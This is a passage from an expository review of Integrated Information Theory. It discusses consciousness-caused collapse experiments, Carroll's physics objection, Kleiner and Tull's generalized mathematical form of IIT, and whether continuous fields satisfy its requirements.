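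McQueen and colleagues describe how to build "Schrödinger's dyad", in which two photons repeatedly exchange states in a loop of optical cable. If one starts in |0⟩ and the other in |+⟩, the pair enters an equal superposition of (0,0) and (1,0). These two states have different Q-shapes in Chalmers and McQueen's model, so the superposition should decay even in perfect isolation. In IIT 4.0, all four states of the pair have the same structure and count as the same experience, so a model based on that version predicts no collapse of this superposition.

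The fast-collapse version will probably fail. Quantum processors already routinely swap qubits in superposition, and a defender would have to explain why repeating the swap doesn't amount to feedback. Chalmers and McQueen expect experimenters to demonstrate ever larger superpositions. They could respond by requiring a minimum Φ for consciousness, slowing the collapse, or replacing IIT with another theory. Without such a change, the model implies that large quantum computers will eventually stop working as designed, because they would enter superpositions of different experiences.

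### Carroll's objection

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues against adding anything mental to known physics. Experiments have confirmed the quantum field theory of ordinary matter for interactions with energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while the chemistry of a living brain involves energies below 100 electronvolts. Anyone who keeps the theory's general framework but thinks the theory fails in brains must suppose that physicists have misjudged the range of energies where it holds by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll would consider a change only if it had exact equations and was consistent with conservation laws and existing experiments.

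He sets aside the idea that consciousness causes collapse, so his paper doesn't directly answer Chalmers and McQueen. Their theory partly meets his standard. It has explicit equations and keeps the Born rule, but it isn't yet consistent with relativity, and it assumes a mapping from physical systems to IIT's networks that nobody has supplied. They also point out a circularity in the usual objections. Philosophers reject a non-physical mind because physics gives it no causal role, while physicists reject consciousness-caused collapse because it seems to require a non-physical mind.

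Opinion remains divided on whether consciousness involves undiscovered laws. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives "significant, if not overwhelmingly high" credence to such laws. Simpson's *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (2024) argues, against Carroll, that the cosmos as a whole could have mental properties without any change to the known laws.

IIT can avoid this dispute because it needs only the transition probabilities that physics already provides, with no new force and no role in collapse. One exception is Tononi and Boly's principle of becoming, which would modify physics and so has to meet Carroll's standard.

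Carroll's second argument, which is harder for IIT to avoid, is that a mental property that leaves all physical behaviour unchanged can't explain why people talk about their experiences. IIT's proponents can reply that experience is identical to the system's own causal structure, not an extra property. But if Findlay and colleagues are right, a computer simulating a person would describe rich experiences in the same words as that person without having any of them.

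### Bits, parities and the chip

If the division into bits is held fixed, ordinary computer memory has zero integration on Tegmark's measure, because each bit can take either value whatever the others are. His table of states of matter has a question mark for the integration of a running computer.

Tegmark's autonomy principle gives some support to the engineer's description of a chip. An ideal computer's bits determine their own future almost perfectly. Mixing in anything from the surroundings would spoil this, because thermal collisions happen about 10¹⁵ times a second, while the clock ticks about 10⁹ times. Tegmark concludes that grouping the bits into one system is the best division available, and much better than any similar one.

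This separates the bits from the silicon around them, but it doesn't divide the bits from one another. Replacing two bits with one of them and their parity leaves the computer exactly as predictable as before, yet the same change had reduced the copying pair's φs from 2 ibits to zero. Locality is a reason to prefer the original bits, though only a weak one if they are side by side.

Experiments on an ordinary processor can't test whether integrated information causes collapse. The processor's surroundings destroy any superposition of different voltages almost immediately, so a collapse caused by integrated information would go unnoticed. Chalmers and McQueen suggest simulating a brain on a quantum computer instead and checking whether the computer's superpositions survive. If they did, that would be evidence that the brain's computational structure doesn't cause collapse, but it wouldn't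 rule out a biological cause.

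## Kleiner and Tull's general mathematical form of the theory

Johannes Kleiner of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and Sean Tull of the company Cambridge Quantum Computing gave a general account of which parts of IIT can change in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, a 2020 preprint published in a journal in 2021. The 2018 and 2023 quantum versions of IIT each kept some steps of the classical calculation and replaced others, but neither included such an account.

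Kleiner and Tull thought that explaining IIT through worked examples hid its mathematical structure. They started from version 3.0 and removed everything the calculation doesn't use. This left an algorithm and a list of the ingredients it needs to run. They call the general scheme a generalized IIT, and any version with the ingredients supplied "an IIT".

### The ingredients

The first ingredient is a class of physical systems. Each system S comes with:

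- a set of possible states
- for each state s, a finite collection of subsystems, each with a state of its own
- a set of partitions, including a trivial one that leaves S whole
- for each partition z, a cut system Sᶻ that also belongs to the class

This list doesn't include binary units, time steps or probabilities. The number of subsystems has to stay the same after a cut, because the algorithm compares the whole and cut systems piece by piece.

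The second ingredient is a space of experiences. Each experience e has an intensity ‖e‖, which is zero or a positive number, and any two experiences e and f have a distance d(e, f). Experiences can also be rescaled, so that r·e has r times the intensity of e. The distance doesn't have to obey the usual rules of geometry, so the distance from e to f could differ from the distance from f to e.

The third ingredient is a cause repertoire and an effect repertoire for every mechanism M and purview P. In IIT 3.0 these are probability distributions, but the algorithm requires only that they belong to a space with intensities and distances. It also requires a rule for what each repertoire becomes when M and P are split into parts.

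### Two levels, one operation

The algorithm measures integration in the same way at both levels. If e is the thing under test and e_z is what it becomes under partition z, then

φ(e) = min d(e, e_z),

where the minimum is over all partitions except the trivial one.

At the first level, e is a repertoire. As in the 2018 quantum version, the algorithm finds each mechanism's core cause and core effect. It then rescales both repertoires to the smaller of the two φ values, and the resulting pair is the mechanism's concept.

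At the second level, e is the collection of all the system's concepts, which Kleiner and Tull call its Q-shape. The algorithm recalculates the Q-shape for each cut version of the system and finds the smallest distance from the original. It repeats this for every subsystem, and the subsystem with the highest value is the major complex, the part that is conscious according to the theory. Rescaling its Q-shape to that value gives the experience E(S, s). The intensity of the experience, ‖E(S, s)‖, is Φ, and the experience rescaled to intensity 1 represents its quality.

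A generalized IIT is therefore a map from physical systems in particular states to experiences.

### Recovering the two published versions

IIT 3.0 is the case where a system consists of finitely many units, each with finitely many states, and a table of transition probabilities. The subsystems are subsets of units, the noise in a cut is the uniform distribution, and the distance is the earth mover's distance.

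The copying pair can serve as a test. In the state (1,0), unit A fixes both the previous and the next state of B. Replacing either link with noise moves half the probability to the other value, a distance of 1/2, so A's and B's concepts each have a φ of 1/2. If noise replaces the connection from B to A, A loses its cause and B loses its effect, but A's effect and B's cause remain. The algorithm weights each change by the concept's φ, so each concept contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and Φ is 1/2.

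An extra step would account for the value of 1 in McQueen and colleagues' paper. After the cut, neither concept has both a cause and an effect, so both have a φ of zero. According to the documentation for PyPhi, the standard software for IIT calculations, such a concept should be replaced with an empty one, so that its remaining cause or effect counts as lost too. This doubles the total to 1. Kleiner and Tull found the step in only one of the papers they consulted and left it out, though they explain how to add it. Their reconstruction matches the main published descriptions of IIT 3.0, but those descriptions don't fully agree with the software.

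Filling in Zanardi and colleagues' density matrices and trace distance gives the 2018 quantum version, but the match is looser. Kleiner and Tull keep everything outside a candidate system in its present state, while Zanardi and colleagues replace it with noise. Kleiner and Tull's formula for a cut also puts one side of the partition into the maximally mixed state before the system evolves, which erases that side's influence on itself as well as on the other side. It therefore gives two idle qubits in independent pure states a Φ of 1/2, although cutting them apart should lose nothing because they don't interact.

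### Systems as wires, processes as boxes

The first paper leaves cuts and repertoires for the user to define. *Integrated Information in Process Theories* (Tull and Kleiner, 2020) shows how to build them from a theory of physics that can be written as diagrams.

In these diagrams, a wire stands for a system and a box stands for a process that turns one system into another. Boxes compose in sequence, by joining the output of one to the input of the next, or in parallel, by drawing them side by side. Two wires side by side form one larger system, and wires can cross. Mathematicians call this structure a symmetric monoidal category. *A Compositional Model of Consciousness based on Consciousness-Only* (2020), by Signorelli, Wang and Khan, describes a process theory as an account of how things happen, "be they mental or physical", that makes no claims about what those things are.

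A box with no input prepares a system in some state, and a box with no output is an observation. Joining the two gives a number, which in most physical theories is a probability.

IIT needs two more symbols. Discarding ends a wire and means that the system on it is ignored from then on. The completely mixed state starts a wire with pure noise. In classical probability, discarding sums the probabilities over a unit's possible states, and the noise is the uniform distribution. In quantum theory, discarding is the partial trace, which gives the density matrix of what remains, and the noise is the maximally mixed state.

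These symbols turn Zanardi and colleagues' procedure for the effect repertoire into a single diagram that covers both kinds of physics. The diagram has noise on every input outside the mechanism and a discarding symbol on every output outside the purview. To get the cause repertoire, one runs the box in reverse and, where necessary, rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Tull and Kleiner describe a third case, which uses mathematical objects called C*-algebras to cover quantum systems, classical systems and mixtures of the two. It could be useful for a quantum device with classical controls. But the classical part of this theory is a simplified version of IIT, and combining quantum systems with the full IIT 3.0 remains future work.

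### Cutting a wire

The diagram for the copying pair represents the whole process as two wires that cross once, with no boxes. Wire A enters at the bottom left and wire B at the bottom right. Because they cross, whatever enters on the right leaves at the top on the left.

Cutting the connection from B to A means cutting the strand that runs from bottom right to top left, which leaves two loose ends. The lower end gets a discarding symbol, because B's old state no longer affects anything. The upper end gets a noise symbol, which makes A's new state random. The other strand stays intact, so B still copies A. Cutting both strands removes every connection between the old states and the new ones.

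Cutting a single connection is easy in this example because each input goes to only one output. Usually a unit affects several others, and a one-way cut has to block some of its influence but not the rest. In the classical diagrams, one copies the unit's state, sends a copy to each output and replaces only the unwanted copies with noise. This is impossible in quantum theory because no process can copy an unknown quantum state. Tull and Kleiner's general version therefore uses a symmetric cut, which blocks all influence between the two sides in both directions. With this cut, the two idle qubits have a Φ of zero, as they should.

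One of IIT's best-known conclusions is that purely feed-forward systems have no consciousness. This follows in IIT 3.0 because a one-way cut against the direction of influence loses nothing. The general version doesn't guarantee it, because its cuts are symmetric. Suppose A flips a fair coin at every step, B copies A, and C copies B. IIT 3.0 gives this chain a Φ of zero. In the general version, a cut between B and C severs the link from B to C, which removes B's effect. The other ways of splitting the chain lose at least as much, so Φ is 1/4 by the rules used for the copying pair.

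### Universal properties

In *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024) use category theory to reformulate IIT's axioms instead of its algorithm. They argue that all six axioms (existence and the five properties of experience) follow from the idea of a universal mapping property, a condition that picks out an object by requiring every relevant thing to relate to it in exactly one way. For example, the overlap of two sets is the set that is contained in both and contains every other set contained in both.

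Phillips and Tsuchiya's main example is the experience of the night sky as an extended space. This space contains spots that overlap, merge and lie inside one another. With an arrow from each spot to every spot that contains it, the spots form a category in which overlaps, unions and the sky as a whole have universal properties. Phillips and Tsuchiya connect this to IIT's rule that "what exists is what exists the most", since a maximum also has a universal property.

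When they first worked through the example, they found that the composition axiom contributed most of the content, while the other axioms more or less restated that some particular space exists. They then added a principle about how local parts of an experience combine into a whole, to show how the axioms might be independent. They present category theory as a way to compare theories rather than a replacement for IIT.

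A universal property identifies an object only up to equivalence. If two overlapping sets of units tie for the highest φs, they are equivalent in a ranking by φs and both satisfy the definition of a maximum, but under IIT 4.0 neither is a complex. Describing the maximum as universal therefore doesn't determine which units are conscious. Universal properties are also very common in mathematics (zero has one among the whole numbers), so having one can't be enough for consciousness.

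In *Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics*, Signorelli, Wang and Coecke (2021) use the diagrams of process theories to model experience more directly. In their toy example, the privacy and unity of experience arise from how the diagrams compose.

### Version 4.0

Kleiner and Tull's algorithm as it stands doesn't cover IIT 4.0. In their scheme, the distance between a system's Q-shape and that of its cut version determines which system is conscious. IIT 4.0 uses φs instead and never compares two whole structures.

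As a result, version 4.0 lacks one of the ingredients on their list. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), including Tononi, acknowledge in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that version 4.0's formulas don't automatically provide a principled distance between cause-effect structures. Without one, IIT can't express how similar two experiences are, such as seeing red and seeing orange.

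Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2020 that the distance should reflect how similar experiences seem to the person having them. Hendren and colleagues propose comparing cause-effect structures using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which might provide such a distance. This method takes two collections of items and searches for the matching that best preserves the distances within each. Researchers have used it to align different people's similarity ratings of 93 colours without assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's. The standard method handles only relations between pairs, while IIT's relations can involve many distinctions at once. An extension is in preparation.

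This would usefully connect IIT's mathematics to data, but it would also bring back the need to justify one distance over the alternatives, which version 4.0 mostly avoids. People's reports could help to settle the choice for colours, but there are no independent reports to check a distance for a chip or a patch of field.

Unlike Kleiner and Tull, Mayeux (2026) keeps binary units in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*. He uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove results about IIT 4.0 for arbitrarily large networks. The networks are rings of N units, in which each unit turns on if an odd number of three units (itself and its next two neighbours) are on.

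If N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the whole ring is a complex. Its φs is above 4 in every state, while that of every smaller part is below 4. When all the units are on,

Φ ≥ 2ᵏ / (2N × 2ᴺ) − 1,

where k is N²/8 rounded down. This lower bound is about 27 million for 20 units and about 10⁴⁶ for 40. Nobody had previously proved that Φ grows at any particular rate in a family of systems that meet all of IIT's requirements.

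Lean requires every definition to be explicit, including what happens when causes or effects tie. Mayeux's bound holds however the ties are broken. But the rings are deterministic, so the cap in the 2025 revision of φs would reduce all these values to zero, and none of the rings would be a complex. The proofs are correct for the original IIT 4.0 formulas, but a formal proof can't establish which formulas the theory should use.

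### How much the general form settles

Kleiner and Tull show that IIT's algorithm doesn't depend on logic gates, or even on probabilities. Anyone extending it to a new kind of matter has a list of what to supply, and can change one ingredient without rebuilding the rest. The list also makes hidden choices easier to see. For example, the two quantum cuts, which look like minor variations, lead to different results on whether two idle qubits are integrated.

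However, someone has to decide which parts of the world count as subsystems, at what grain, and how to measure distance, and the algorithm accepts almost any choice. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, who based their simpler account on Kleiner and Tull's, allow any measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. If someone defined every distance as zero, Kleiner and Tull's algorithm would still run, but it would classify nothing as conscious.

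The repertoires don't have to describe causes and effects. Tull and Kleiner say the repertoires should satisfy further axioms that guarantee a causal interpretation and ideally allow only one choice of repertoires in each theory of physics, but they don't provide these axioms. In the published version of the first paper, Kleiner and Tull say they neither defend nor criticise its mathematical structures as a model of consciousness. The general form therefore provides no evidence that any particular version of the theory is true.

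Kleiner and Tull acknowledge that their algorithm also has IIT 3.0's problem with ties. They suggest that a version built on limits from category theory might solve this, but nobody appears to have worked one out.

### Does a field meet the requirements?

Kleiner and Tull wanted their framework to help reconcile IIT with modern physics. They propose definitions that handle continuous time and unlimited variables, but they don't find these satisfying as a general version of IIT. A continuous field meets some of their requirements but not all.

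| Requirement | What a continuous field offers |
|---|---|
| States | The field's possible configurations |
| Finitely many subsystems | None, unless someone chooses a grid |
| Cuts that produce another valid system | Doubtful, because the field's values at neighbouring points aren't independent |
| Noise | No uniform distribution or uniform measure |
| Distances between experiences | Many options, with no rule for choosing |

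The theory might be able to handle infinitely many subsystems. Tull and Kleiner's diagrams allow endlessly divisible systems, such as a region of space. But the algorithm then has to find a maximum among infinitely many candidates, and there may not be one. In that case, Kleiner and Tull define the answer to be the empty system. By this convention alone, a field whose integration kept increasing at finer scales would have no experience.

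For continuous time, Kleiner and Tull replace the next step with a trajectory and prefer to take the limit as time goes to infinity. This works badly for fields. Waves in a perfectly reflecting box never settle down, so the limit doesn't exist. If friction or radiation does bring the field to rest, it usually ends in the same state wherever it started, so its present state has no lasting effect and φ is zero. They also mention using a fixed time interval, which would avoid both problems but require choosing the interval.

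The most serious gap is in the treatment of noise. For a variable without limits, Kleiner and Tull replace the uniform distribution with a uniform measure, such as ordinary length or volume. They say a standard uniform measure exists for all relevant classical systems. The total volume may be infinite, so they average over a large region of finite volume. The result could depend on the region, but the calculation is at least possible for a neuron's membrane voltage.

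This isn't true of fields. A field's configurations form a space with infinitely many dimensions. In the usual spaces of this kind, a ball of radius 1 can hold infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4. A uniform measure would give all the small balls the same volume, so if that volume is above zero, the large ball's volume is infinite. The same argument works for balls of every size, so no region around a configuration has a volume that is both finite and above zero, and a uniform average can't be defined.

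One could use different noise, such as the random fluctuations of a field at a given temperature. Someone would then have to choose the temperature, and IIT's developers want a quantity that doesn't depend on an observer's choices. Tull and Kleiner's diagrams also require the noise on two systems together to be the same as independent noise on each. Thermal fluctuations in neighbouring regions of a field are generally correlated, so they don't meet this condition.

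The diagrams' wires may not be able to represent parts of a quantum field. Cutting a system in two requires one wire for each part, and the two together must make up the whole. In the standard rigorous treatment of quantum fields, a region and its surroundings are so entangled that the whole doesn't split into a separate system for each.

Placing a classical field on a finite grid, with a limited range of values at each point, would supply the missing noise and a finite list of subsystems. The grid points would then be units in IIT's usual sense. The researcher would have to choose their spacing, their range of values and the variable in which probability is uniform.
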